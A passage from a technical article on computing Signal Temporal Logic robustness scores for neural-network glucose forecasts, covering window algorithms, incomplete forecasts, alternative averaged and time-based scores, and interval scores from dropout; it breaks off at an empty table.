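| 4 | −2 | −2 | score at step 1: −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −2, 4 | score at step 2: −2 |
| 6 | 12 | −2, 4, 12 | score at step 3: −2 |
| 7 | 21 | −2, 4, 12, 21 | score at step 4: −2 |

If a ninth value arrived, the algorithm would remove −2 from the front, and the new minimum would be 4 or the ninth margin, whichever was lower. For "eventually", the algorithm is the same with the comparisons reversed.

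Each step enters the queue once and leaves at most once. A comparison either removes a step or ends the removals for the current value. Each of these happens at most N times for N values, so there are at most 2N comparisons in total. The example takes 7, against 15 for the direct method. Lemire's algorithm computes the maximum and minimum together with at most 3 comparisons per value, while the direct method needs up to 2w − 2. For a one-day window of five-minute readings, these limits are 3 and 574.

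The choice of algorithm matters little for one 12-value forecast, but it matters more for long recordings. Lemire found the direct method still viable for windows shorter than 10. Donzé and colleagues compared the program in their Breach toolbox with an older algorithm in the tool S-TaLiRo. On signals of 100,000 samples, Breach computed "eventually" in about 0.02 seconds for every window they tried, while the older algorithm took 16.6 seconds for the shortest window and 27.3 for the longest. On signals of 100 samples, the older algorithm was faster for "eventually".

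"Until" needs an extra step because each possible endpoint has its own condition on the values before it. Donzé and colleagues split a bounded "until" into simpler parts. When the window starts at the current step, φ U[0,b] ψ has the same score as F[0,b]ψ ∧ (φ U ψ), where the second "until" has no deadline and a single backward pass computes it. For (x > 70) U[0,3] (x > 80) at step 3 of the forecast, the "eventually" scores 2 and the "until" without a deadline scores −2. The conjunction takes the smaller score, −2, which matches the table in the previous section.

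With fixed time steps, every trace has at most as many values as the signal, so the total cost grows with the number of operators times the signal length. Donzé and colleagues work in continuous time, where they connect the samples by straight lines. Two such lines can cross between samples, which adds a corner to their minimum. These extra points can accumulate through the tree, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. On random formulas with up to 20 levels of binary operators, some traces had more than 10,000 times as many points as the original signal. The researchers doubt that people write such deeply nested requirements, since they are hard to understand.

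Researchers who train neural networks with the score also care how well the computation runs in parallel. Lemire's queue handles values one after another. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) instead copies the trace into a large array with one column per starting step, masks the entries outside each window, and takes all the minima or maxima at once. This suits graphics processors but uses much more memory. For long windows, memory use grows with the square of the signal length, and with its cube for "until".

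*ScanSTL* (Alcan, 2026) avoids the large array by cutting the trace into blocks as long as the window. For each position in a block, the program stores the minimum from the block's start to that position and the minimum from that position to the block's end. A window either coincides with a block or crosses one boundary, so two stored numbers are enough to find its minimum. In the example, the blocks are (26, 18, 9, 3) and (−2, 4, 12, 21). For the window starting at step 1, the program takes the smaller of 3, the minimum of the rest of the first block, and −2, the first value of the second block.

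A related method handles "until". In one robot-planning test with 300 time steps, Alcan calculates that the masking method needs about 259 MB for each array in its "until", and the block method about 10 kB for each list. Over nine test formulas on an ordinary processor, Alcan's program was on average 243 times as fast as STLCG++ for signals of 512 steps, but about six times as fast for 32 steps. On a graphics processor, masking was faster for "always" and "eventually" at 128 and 512 steps. Someone scoring hour-long glucose forecasts can choose whichever method is more convenient.

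### Where the forecast runs out

At steps 5, 6 and 7, the window of G[0,3](x > 70) extends past the last predicted value. A program can leave these scores undefined, shorten the window to the values it has, or return the range of possible scores. To compute that range, suppose the glucose sensor reads from 40 to 400 mg/dL, so an unknown reading has a margin between −30 and 330.

| Step | Values available | Undefined | Shortened window | Range of possible scores |
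|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 of 4 | −2 | −2 | exactly −2 |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | no score | 4 | −30 to 4 |
| 6 | 2 of 4 | no score | 12 | −30 to 12 |
| 7 | 1 of 4 | no score | 21 | −30 to 21 |

Shortening is common, partly because it gives every trace the same length, but it biases "always" scores upward. Leaving values out of a minimum can raise it but never lower it, so a shortened "always" scores at least as high as the full one. In the table, each shortened score is the highest value the full score could take. Over the five decided steps, the average score is −1 and one verdict in five is yes. Including the three shortened scores raises the average to 4 and the share of yes verdicts to half, for the same forecast.

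For "eventually", shortening the window biases the score downward instead, because leaving values out of a maximum can only lower it. Suppose the forecast stopped after its first five values, at the reading of 68. The second example formula would then score −7 at step 4, since glucose is below 75 and no recovery follows. The full eight values include the recovery to 82, so the correct score is 2. A monitor that shortened windows would raise an alarm only because the forecast ended. When a formula contains both operators, the error can have either sign.

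A window that starts later than the current step can be empty near the end of the signal. Alcan gives an empty "always" +∞ and an empty "eventually" or "until" −∞, the values that leave a minimum or maximum unchanged. Donzé and colleagues also shorten windows, but leave the score undefined when the window starts after the signal ends. Under the recursive rules published by Chevallier and colleagues, an "always" with an empty window fails, although it should hold by their own definition of the operator.

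Kapoor and colleagues let users fill in the missing values, for example by repeating the last one. For any window that still contains the last value, repeating it gives exactly the same score as shortening the window, and therefore the same bias, because duplicating a value doesn't change the minimum or maximum.

Deshmukh and colleagues developed the range of possible scores to monitor a system while it runs. Their rules for computing the range resemble those for an ordinary score. A known value has a single margin, while an unknown value has every margin the signal's limits allow. Negation swaps the two ends of the range and flips their signs. The rules take the minimum or maximum of the lower ends and of the upper ends separately, so Lemire's algorithm still works if it runs once on each.

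With real readings, a range can only shrink or stay the same as data arrive. For example, if the readings match the example, the score for the window of G[0,3](x > 70) that starts at step 3 lies between −30 and 3 after the 73. After the 68, it lies between −30 and −2, so the requirement has already failed with two readings still to come. The score isn't known to be exactly −2 until the 82 arrives at step 6. Deshmukh and colleagues use such early results to stop slow simulations of car systems. In most of their experiments, this saved 10–20% of the simulation time and added less than 1% in overhead.

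The range can also give exact scores at steps where the formula horizon does not allow them. In the second example, the horizon allows scores only up to step 2. But whatever values follow the forecast, the implication scores at least 11 at step 6 and at least 16 at step 7, because glucose is already above 80. The whole formula therefore scores exactly −2 at step 3 and 2 at step 4.

Deshmukh and colleagues state that their rules give precisely the range of scores that some continuation could produce. Their proof shows only that every possible score lies inside the computed range, which may be wider. For example, the rules give x > 70 ∨ x ≤ 70 a range from −30 to 330 when the reading is unknown. The true minimum is 0, because one of the two parts always has a margin of at least 0. A computed range that is entirely positive or entirely negative can still be trusted, but when the range includes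 zero, the result may already be decided.

For formulas without deadlines, the ranges are often useless. "Always eventually above 80" stays undecided however many readings arrive, because the next dip might be permanent. For these formulas, Deshmukh and colleagues use a "nominal" score, which is biased because it shortens the windows. Bounded formulas don't need it. When comparing forecasters, undefined steps are best left out of the average. In a live monitor, the range shows how much the final score could still vary.

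### Replacing predictions with readings

As real readings replace the predicted ones, the monitor has to recompute the scores. Suppose the first four readings match the forecast, but the fifth is 72 instead of 68, as in the example at the start. Before the fifth reading arrives, the score of G[0,3](x > 70) at step 1 is −2, based on three real readings and one predicted one. Afterwards it is 2. If the rest of the forecast stays the same, the scores at steps 2, 3 and 4 also change from −2 to 2, so none of the four steps violates the formula any longer.

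The rest of the forecast usually changes too, because the network makes a new one with each reading, so each step receives many scores. With 12-value forecasts, a new one every five minutes and a horizon of 3, each step gets nine scores from predicted values alone, then three from a mix of readings and predictions, and then one from readings alone. A useful log records both the step each score refers to and when the monitor computed it. Without both, one predicted dip may appear as dozens of violations, since every new forecast that contains it can produce up to four.

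Lindemann and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose the step being scored. If the requirement starts at time 0, the monitor keeps scoring step 0, and real readings gradually replace the predictions in its window. This suits a task with a fixed start, such as a flight. If the requirement starts at the current time, the window moves forward with each reading and always needs predictions up to the formula horizon. A glucose alarm normally works this way. For G[0,3](x > 70), it uses the current reading and the next three predictions, and the remaining nine predictions don't affect that score.

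It helps to compute the range of possible scores from the readings alone, as well as the score that includes the forecast. Just before the fifth reading arrives, the range at step 1 is −30 to 3 and the predicted score is −2, so the predicted violation depends entirely on the forecast. Once the whole range is below zero, no later forecast can reverse the verdict. This guarantee doesn't hold if the range is computed with predicted values treated as known, because the next forecast may change them.

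### Formulas that look backward

Many monitors avoid unknown values by using past-time operators. "Historically", written H[a,b]φ, means that φ held at every step from b steps ago to a steps ago, and "once", O[a,b]φ, means that it held at one or more of them. "Since" is the backward version of "until". The scores use the same minima and maxima, but over earlier steps. For the example forecast, H[0,3](x > 70) scores 3, −2, −2, −2 and −2 at steps 3 to 7. G[0,3](x > 70) has the same scores three steps earlier, at steps 0 to 4.

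*RTAMT* converts bounded future formulas into past ones automatically, a procedure called pastification. The inner part of the second example, (x < 75) → F[0,2](x > 80), becomes

O[2,2](x < 75) → O[0,2](x > 80)

The converted formula requires that if glucose was below 75 ten minutes ago, it has been above 80 at some point since. Its score always equals the original formula's score two steps earlier. The delay remains, but the program can now give a definite score at every step from the data it has. The missing values move to the start of the signal, where there isn't yet enough history.

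A past-time formula can still give advance warning if the monitor evaluates it at a future step of the forecast. H[0,3](x > 70) evaluated at the third predicted step covers the current reading and the next three predictions, the same values that G[0,3](x > 70) covers at the current step.

Neural networks can help with past-time monitoring even without forecasting. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) monitors traffic scenes from camera images, where the distances and speeds in the formula are not directly measured. One monitor estimates only the current margins from the images, stores them, and computes the temporal operators from this history. Another uses a network to directly estimate the scores of a fixed set of "historically" and "once" formulas. The monitor that stores margins has an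 easier learning task and gave tighter guaranteed lower bounds on the score for short windows. For long windows, the direct estimates gave bounds up to four times as tight. So predicting a score for a whole long window can be better than combining many uncertain margins, even when the operators are simple to compute.

### Between the samples

Every score so far depends only on the values at five-minute steps. If glucose is 71 at one reading, falls to 67 and returns to 71 by the next, both margins are 1 and the trace shows no violation. Chevallier and colleagues point out that the same requirement can be true or false for the same underlying process, depending on the sample times. A forecaster trained on five-minute data predicts values only at those steps, so a more accurate network still wouldn't detect dips between readings.

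A limit on the rate of change determines how large the margin has to be. If glucose changes by at most 3 mg/dL per minute, it can fall at most 7.5 mg/dL below the lower of two readings taken five minutes apart, because it needs half the interval to rise again. A score above 7.5 for G[0,3](x > 70) therefore rules out a hidden dip between the readings in the window, but the score of 3 at step 0 does not. Equivalently, one can check the sampled values against 77.5 instead of 70.

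Drawing a straight line between the readings doesn't reveal hidden dips, since a line is never lower than both its ends, but it can change the score of other formulas. For example, F[0,1]((x > 76) ∧ (x < 80)) at step 5 covers the readings 74 and 82. Neither lies between 76 and 80, and the score from the samples is −2. The line between them passes through 78, where both margins are 2, so the score in continuous time is 2. Ghorbel and Prabhu call the version that uses only the samples pointwise semantics. The continuous version needs an assumption about the values between samples, usually that they follow a straight line or stay constant until the next sample.

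Missing readings cause a different problem for programs that count steps. If a sensor skips one reading, four consecutive values cover 20 minutes instead of 15, and the program applies G[0,3] to the wrong period. Such a program needs the gaps filled in first, and the filled-in values then affect the score. Chevallier and colleagues use time stamps instead of step counts. Their evaluator subtracts the actual time gap from both ends of the window as it moves from one sample to the next, and it checks the inner formula whenever the shifted window contains zero.

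### Tools

Papers from 2025 and 2026 describe four of the tools below. Breach and S-TaLiRo are older. Ghorbel and Prabhu list both among tools that use the score to search for inputs that make a system fail.

| Tool | Signals | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| RTAMT | Equal steps, or time-stamped values held constant between samples | Scores for complete recordings or arriving data, with future and past operators |
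| Breach | Time-stamped values joined by straight lines | Complete score traces, using the sliding-window algorithm |
| S-TaLiRo | Time-stamped values | Scores that guide a search for violations |
| STLCG++ | Equal steps | Score traces and their gradients, in JAX or PyTorch |
| ScanSTL | Equal steps | Score traces and their gradients, in JAX |
| GradSTL | Values with any time stamps | A smoothed score and its gradients, for use with PyTorch |

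RTAMT is a reasonable starting point for checking forecasts from a trained network. It runs from Python, has a faster C++ version for live use, and connects to the robotics system ROS and the simulation software Simulink. The last three tools provide gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the signal and are useful mainly for training.

*RTAMT* can also separate a system's inputs from its outputs, which helps with "if … then" requirements. One example requires a grant signal to reach 3 within five time units whenever a request signal reaches 3. In one run, the request signal stays at least 1 below its threshold. The ordinary score is 1, which looks like a narrow pass, but the score that allows only the output to change is +∞ because no grant was due. The second glucose formula has the same ambiguity, since a forecast that never falls below 75 satisfies it without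 showing any recovery.

Scores from different tools are not always comparable. For example, RTAMT and ScanSTL follow opposite conventions for the endpoint of "until", which can reverse the sign of a score, as in the previous section.

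## Averages and time shifts as alternatives to the worst-case margin

The standard score of an "always" formula depends on a single reading, however long the window is. Take G[0,7](x > 70), which requires eight readings in a row above 70, and apply it to two forecasts:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dip | 96 | 88 | 79 | 73 | 68 | 74 | 82 | 91 |
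| Long stay | 96 | 88 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

Both score −2, although the first has one reading below 70 and the second has six. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) calls this dependence on one time step "locality". It uses "masking" for cases where one part of a formula determines the whole score, as in the earlier requirement on glucose and insulin.

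The criticism comes mainly from control engineering, where a program repeatedly adjusts a planned path to raise its score. The standard score rises only when the worst point improves, so improvements elsewhere have no effect on it. The objection is weaker in monitoring, because the score's dependence on the worst reading also guarantees that errors smaller than the margin leave the verdict unchanged. Most of the alternatives lose this guarantee in at least some cases.

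### Averaging the margins

A plain average of the margins doesn't work. It gives 11.4 for the single dip and 4 for the long stay, both positive, although both forecasts violate the requirement. An averaged score needs some way to stop good readings from cancelling bad ones.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this with two formulas. For "always" over N steps with margins r₁ to r_N, the arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) score is:

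- (1/N) × the sum of min(rᵢ, 0), if any margin is zero or negative
- the N-th root of (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + r_N), minus 1, if all margins are positive

A violated "always" therefore gets its average shortfall, with good readings counted as zero. "And" follows the same formulas, and "or" and "eventually" mirror them. The margins must first be scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For a sensor that reads from 40 to 400 mg/dL, this means dividing them by 360. Converted back to mg/dL, the single dip scores −2/8 = −0.25 and the long stay scores −12/8 = −1.5.

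The sign of the AGM score still matches the verdict, except at zero, but for a satisfied "always" the score no longer guarantees that smaller errors leave the verdict unchanged. The first four readings of the single-dip forecast have margins of 26, 18, 9 and 3 mg/dL. Their AGM score for G[0,3](x > 70) is 13.9 mg/dL, yet a fall of 3 mg/dL in the last reading breaks the requirement. Mehdipour and colleagues state that any perturbation up to the score leaves satisfaction unchanged, but this is contradicted by one of their own examples, in which a signal with a lowest margin of 0.1 gets an AGM score of 0.41.

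The AGM score also jumps at the threshold. If the fourth reading were 70.1, the score would be about 13.1, but at 69.9 it would be −0.025. A forecast that barely meets the requirement can therefore get a high score.

The guarantee does hold for a violated "always", because the average shortfall can't exceed the worst one. It also holds for a satisfied "eventually" over a single predicate. Formulas that nest one operator inside the other can combine cases where the guarantee holds with cases where it fails, so it doesn't hold for their AGM scores in general.

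Uzun and colleagues remove the jump with a different pair of means. Leaving out optional weights and a tiny constant that makes the score smooth, their generalised mean score for "always" is:

- the N-th root of r₁r₂…r_N, if all margins are positive
- −((1/N) × the sum of |min(rᵢ, 0)|²ᵖ)^(1/(2p)), if any margin is negative

The user chooses p, a whole number. With p = 1, the second formula is the root mean square of the shortfalls, which gives −0.71 for the single dip and −1.73 for the long stay. With p = 10, the scores are −1.80 and −1.97, and both approach the standard score of −2 as p grows. Uzun and colleagues prove that this score has the same sign as the standard score.

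Increasing p moves the score toward the worst-case margin only when "always" is violated. When all margins are positive, p does not appear in the formula, so the four readings above score 10.6 for any p, although the tolerated error is still 3. Recent work on trajectory planning, including *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), uses a simplified version with p = 1 and equal weights.

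*Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2025) defines a broader family of scores based on power means. The family includes many earlier scores, and its parameters set how cautious the score is. A power mean raises each number to a power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. For margins of 26, 18, 9 and 3, it gives 14 at q = 1, 7.4 at q = −1 and 3.4 at q = −10. It reaches the minimum, 3, only in the limit as q approaches −∞, so every finite q overstates how much error this forecast can tolerate.

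Averages can also give a brief, deep dip the same score as a long, shallow one. If one forecast has a single reading of 54 and stays above 70 otherwise, while another stays at 68 for all eight readings, both have an AGM score of −2. The standard scores are −16 and −2, and the generalised mean with p = 1 gives −5.7 and −2. The generalised mean squares the shortfalls, which gives deep dips more influence and probably suits glucose better than a simple average. The AGM score also depends on the window length, so a single dip of 2 scores −0.25 over eight readings but −0.17 over twelve.

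### Sums and weights

Adding the shortfalls avoids this dilution. Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019) proposed a cumulative score in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*. In the version by Jeannin, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic*, the score has a positive and a negative part, and "eventually" adds each part over the window. For F[0,7](x < 70), which means "glucose falls below 70 at some point", the positive part is 2 for the single dip and 12 for the long stay. Multiplying these numbers by five minutes gives the approximate area between the curve and the threshold.

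The positive and negative parts have to stay separate. For example, F[0,1](x > 80) holds for readings of 68 and 82, but its parts are 2 and −12, which add up to −10. Jeannin and colleagues give conditions that guarantee a correct sign. These conditions allow a sum for the positive part of "eventually" but not for the negative part. A sum is also a poor measure of tolerated error, since the long stay's 12 disappears if every reading rises by 2.

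Weights account for some limits or times mattering more than others. *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) first scales the weights in each operator so that they add up to 1. For an "and", it then multiplies each part's score by 1 − w if the score is positive and by w if it is negative, where w is that part's weight, and takes the minimum as usual.

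Weighting the limits can separate steady forecasts of 73 and 177, which both score 3 without weights when glucose must stay between 70 and 180. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower limit and 0.2 on the upper one, the forecast of 73 scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the forecast of 177 scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A steady 67 scores −2.4 and a steady 183 scores −0.6, so a forecast near the lower limit scores worse than one equally close to the upper limit, whether both are inside the range or both are outside it.

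Weighted minima keep the correct sign. They also keep the guarantee about errors, because every multiplier is below 1, so the score can only understate the standard one. But the score still depends on one reading, so with equal weights on all eight steps, the single dip and the long stay both score −0.25.

Combining weights with averages removes that limitation. For a satisfied "eventually", the weighted AGM score multiplies each positive margin by its weight and adds the results. Suppose F[0,3](x > 80) describes a recovery, and each step has half the weight of the one before. If the only reading above 80 is an 82, the score is 0.53 when it occurs at step 1 and 0.13 when it occurs at step 3. The standard score is 2 in both cases. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) states that the earlier averaged STL, which takes weighted averages over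 time for some operators, also rewards prompt satisfaction.

### Shifting the forecast in time

A forecaster may predict a dip of the right depth at the wrong time. Time robustness, which Donzé and Maler introduced alongside their score for values, measures how far a signal can shift in time before the verdict may change. For a predicate, it counts the consecutive steps in one direction that have the same truth value as the current step. The count is positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. Larger formulas combine these counts with the usual sign changes, minima and maxima.

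Counting forward shows how much earlier than predicted events could arrive, and counting backward shows how much later. Papers use the term "left robustness" differently. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it for delays, while *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) describes it as a bound on shifts to the left.

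In the next example, the forecast has the right values but is two steps late. Its first two values, 109 and 103, are the real readings from the ten minutes before step 0. The time scores count forward and include only steps within the forecast.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real glucose | 96 | 88 | 79 | 73 | 68 | 74 | 82 | 91 |
| Late forecast | 109 | 103 | 96 | 88 | 79 | 73 | 68 | 74 |
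| Real score of G[0,3](x > 70) | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | open | open | open |
| Forecast score of G[0,3](x > 70) | 18 | 9 | 3 | −2 | −2 | open | open | open |
| Time score of x > 70 in the forecast | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time score of G[0,3](x > 70) in the forecast | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | open | open | open |

At step 1 the forecast satisfies the requirement by a comfortable margin of 9, but the real readings violate it by 2. The time score is 1, so the verdict would stay the same if the predicted values arrived one step early. The real values arrive two steps earlier than predicted, which changes the verdict. The whole error is a delay, but the RMSE of 13.8 shows only that the forecast is poor. If a forecaster is known to lag by about two steps, a time score below 2 is a useful warning.

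Zero is a more serious problem for time scores than for the standard score. The forecast satisfies the formula at step 2 and violates it at step 3, but both time scores are 0. Rodionova and colleagues prove that a positive time score implies satisfaction and a negative one implies violation, but with a score of zero, either is possible. Zeros are also more common because time scores are whole numbers of steps. Under "always", any dip that lasts one reading gets a time score of 0, so a monitor also needs the Boolean verdict. For G[0,7](x > 70), the single dip at the start of this section gets 0 and the long stay gets −5.

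Cairoli and colleagues define the count using the whole formula's verdict instead of each predicate's. At step 3 of the late forecast, the window that starts one step later also contains the 68, so the count is −1, which indicates the violation. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) similarly shifts the whole signal and requires the verdict to hold in both directions. Shifting the whole signal doesn't cover cases where glucose changes earlier than predicted and insulin changes later. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* proposes a score that lets different predicates shift in opposite directions.

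A time score provides no guarantee about errors in the values. A forecast that stays at 71 mg/dL for an hour tolerates large shifts in time but fails if the readings are 1 mg/dL lower. Donzé and Maler therefore also defined a combined space-time score, which measures the tolerated shift for a chosen margin. The score trace already gives much the same information for shifts of the whole signal. The late forecast's trace from step 0 is 18, 9, 3 and −2, so the margin is 9 if everything happens one step earlier and 3 if everything happens two steps earlier, and a shift of three steps breaks the requirement. If the required margin is at least 5, the forecast can tolerate a shift of only one step.

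### How soon a signal recovers and how long it holds

After a violation, it can matter more how quickly glucose recovers, and whether it stays up, than how far it fell. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, express this with the formula

¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

It requires φ to become true within α steps and then hold for β steps. The window [0,β) excludes step β. The score is a pair of numbers. The first is α minus the recovery time, and the second is the length of time φ then holds, minus β.

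Let φ be x > 70, with α = 2 and β = 2, and start at the first low reading. The forecast with the single dip recovers after one step and stays above 70 for the three remaining values, so its pair is (1, 1). The forecast with the long stay never recovers. In that case, Chen and colleagues count the recovery time as the number of values left, which is six, and the holding time as zero, giving (−4, −2). The pairs distinguish the two forecasts but don't measure how low glucose falls. A dip to 40 with the same timing would also get (1, 1). The forecast's length also limits the second number, since glucose might have stayed above 70 for hours after the last value.

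Chen and colleagues count only the first recovery. The simpler formula F[0,α] G[0,β) φ could hold because of a later one, making it unclear which recovery to measure. The requirement is met if both numbers in the pair are positive and fails if either is negative. With β = 3, the single dip still meets the requirement, but its pair is (1, 0), so a zero again has to be checked separately.

Some pairs have no natural order. For example, (3, 3) has a faster recovery but (2, 5) has a longer hold, so an "or" between them keeps both. But (1, 1) ranks above (−2, 3), because the second pair misses its recovery deadline. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen and Paoletti, 2022) searches for controls that improve both numbers and returns the full set of best compromises. The user then has to choose among them, which is sensible for a controller but awkward for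 an alarm with one cutoff.

The table compares the scores on the two forecasts. The AGM values are in mg/dL.

| Score | Single dip | Long stay | Guarantee about errors in the values | What it measures better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −2 | −2 | yes | worst depth |
| AGM | −0.25 | −1.5 | not for a satisfied "always" | average shortfall |
| Generalised mean, p = 1 | −0.71 | −1.73 | not for a satisfied "always" | duration, with more weight on deep dips |
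| Weighted minimum, equal weights | −0.25 | −0.25 | yes, but understated | priorities, when the weights differ |
| Cumulative, for F[0,7](x < 70) | 2 | 12 | no | total shortfall |
| Time robustness, counted forward | 0 | −5 | no, only about time shifts | timing |
| Resiliency, from the first low reading | (1, 1) | (−4, −2) | no | recovery and holding time |

### Published comparisons

The experiments comparing these scores come from control and the search for faults, and none use neural network forecasts. Mehdipour and colleagues (2019) planned a simulated robot's path through two regions, each with its own deadline. One plan maximised the AGM score and the other maximised a smooth approximation of the standard score. They then added random noise to the controls in 100 simulations at different noise levels. On average, the AGM plan failed in 41% of cases and the other plan in 58%.

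The task explains much of the difference. Both requirements were "eventually" requirements, and the AGM score is higher when the robot stays in a region for several steps, so the robot had more than one chance to meet each requirement. The test had no "always" requirements, where a high average can hide a narrow margin.

Uzun and colleagues planned a nine-point path for a simulated vehicle that had to be inside a circle at any one of those points. Optimising a smooth version of the standard score moved only the second point, which was closest to the circle at the start. The speed limit kept that point from reaching the circle, so the plan failed, even though later points could have reached it. Optimising the generalised mean avoids this failure because it also moves the other points toward the circle.

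Jeannin and colleagues counted how many iterations a search needed to find a violation in four simulated systems. On two car models, all five scores they tested took the same number, 4 on one and 2 on the other. The remaining systems separated them:

| Score | Projectile | Robot path |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26 | 55 |
| Additive | 26 | 63 |
| Mean alternative | 49 | 56 |
| Constant size, only the sign varies | 127 | 178 |
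| TeLEx, which favours a tight fit to the limit | 350 | 358 |

The standard score was at least as fast as every alternative, including the two based on sums and means. Jeannin and colleagues report one number per case, with no measure of spread, so small differences such as 55 versus 56 mean little.

These results concern scores that guide a search or a plan, and they may not carry over to ranking forecasters. A more relevant test would be to turn each score into a low-glucose alarm and compare the alarms the way Namazi and Shakeri compared forecasters.

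## Scoring forecasts that give a range at each step

A predicted reading of 73 mg/dL is 3 above the threshold of 70, however uncertain the prediction is. If the forecaster's errors are usually below 1 mg/dL, the actual reading will probably be above 70, but if they often reach 20, it could easily be below. The scores described so far don't reflect this difference because they are computed from one predicted value per step. An interval forecast, also called a flowpipe, gives a range of values at each step. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ma, Stankovic and colleagues, 2021) extended STL to such forecasts.

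### Getting a range from dropout

Most recurrent networks return the same forecast whenever they receive the same history. Dropout switches off random parts of a network. Engineers commonly use it during training, so the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one part, and turn it off for predictions. Ma and colleagues apply it at prediction time and run the network N times. Each run uses a slightly different network, so the forecasts vary.

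The four versions of dropout considered are Bernoulli dropout, which switches off whole neurons, Bernoulli dropConnect, which switches off single connections, and two Gaussian versions, which multiply connections by random numbers around 1. A rate p sets how much of the network stays active.

The N runs give N predicted values for each step. Ma and colleagues compute their mean θ and standard deviation σ, treat the values as normally distributed, and define the range at that step as

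θ ± δσ/√N

where δ depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. (Read literally, their expression for δ gives about −0.06 at that level, but 1.96 is clearly what they mean.)

Dividing by √N changes what the range describes. Suppose 30 runs predict a mean of 74 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 10. About 95% of such runs fall within θ ± 1.96σ, or 54.4 to 93.6. Dividing σ by √30 shrinks the range to 70.4–77.6, which shows how precisely 30 runs determine the mean. The patient's glucose may well fall outside this narrower range, which lies entirely above 70 even though the wider one extends far below it. More runs would narrow the range further without adding any information about the patient.

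Even the wide range measures only how much the runs differ, which depends on the type and rate of dropout. If the patient eats a snack that the network has no data about, every run may be wrong in the same direction.

### Strong and weak satisfaction

Ma and colleagues call their logic STL-U, for Signal Temporal Logic with Uncertainty. Each predicate carries a confidence level, which determines the width of the range. A forecast strongly satisfies x > 70 at a step if every value in the range is above 70, and weakly satisfies it if at least one value is. Larger formulas follow these rules:

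- "And" and "always" hold strongly if all their parts hold strongly, and weakly if all their parts hold weakly.
- "Eventually" holds strongly if its inner formula holds strongly at one or more steps in the window, and likewise for weakly.
- "Not φ" holds strongly if φ does not hold weakly, and holds weakly if φ does not hold strongly.

Strong satisfaction implies weak satisfaction. Ma and colleagues recommend the strong version for safety requirements and the weak one for softer goals, such as saving energy.

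Checking the two ends of the range is enough for x > 70, but not for every predicate. For example, |x − 100| > 5 holds at both ends of the range from 90 to 110 but fails in the middle, so the program has to find the lowest margin anywhere in the range.

### At what confidence level does it hold?

Users may not know which confidence level to choose, so STL-U can also compute the levels at which a formula holds. For a predicate, the program finds the distance from the mean to the nearest value that violates the predicate. The highest level that gives strong satisfaction is the probability that a value drawn from the normal distribution falls within that distance of the mean. If the mean is 74, the standard deviation is 10 and the predicate requires values above 70, the distance is 4 and the level is 31%. If the mean violates the predicate, no level gives strong satisfaction.

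"And" and "always" take the lowest level of their parts, and "or" and "eventually" take the highest. In an example by Ma and colleagues, the formula is

G[1,3](x > 8) ∧ F[1,3](x < 10)

The levels for x > 8 are 20%, 49% and 68% at the three steps, so "always" gets the lowest, 20%. "Eventually" gets 55%, and the whole formula gets 20%.

The result is much like a robustness score with each margin measured in standard deviations. Glucose and insulin margins then share a scale, so nobody has to choose a tolerance for each. But the level is not the probability that the requirement holds. In the glucose example, a normal distribution has 66% of its values above 70, while the level is 31%, because the calculation also excludes harmless values above 78.

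This calculation leaves out the √N in the definition of the range. With 30 runs, the range as defined is narrower and would stay above 70 at levels up to about 97%, not 31%. The mismatch only makes the answer cautious for strong satisfaction, but it makes a theorem about weak satisfaction false. If the mean is 66, the calculation guarantees weak satisfaction at any level above 31%, but the 50% range defined by Ma and colleagues runs from 64.8 to 67.2 and contains no value above 70. Removing the √N from the range makes it match the calculation.

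### Scores for a range

STL-U's verdicts don't show how far a forecast is from the threshold. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) added a robustness score that is an interval. A predicate's interval runs from its lowest to its highest margin over the predicted range. Larger formulas combine these intervals by the rules Deshmukh and colleagues use for missing readings, except that the range of each unknown value comes from the forecast instead of the sensor's limits.

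In the paper's glucose example, the predicted range is 60 to 80 mg/dL at one step and 40 to 65 mg/dL at a later one. For the requirement that glucose always stay above 70 mg/dL, the scores at these steps are [−10, 10] and [−30, −5]. The "always" operator takes the smallest lower bound and the smallest upper bound, which gives [−30, −5]. Earlier steps don't change this result because their ranges are higher. Every signal within the forecast therefore violates the requirement, by 5 to 30 mg/dL.

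The example forecast used so far has no ranges. Suppose its first value could be off by 2 mg/dL in either direction, and each later value by 2 more than the one before:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
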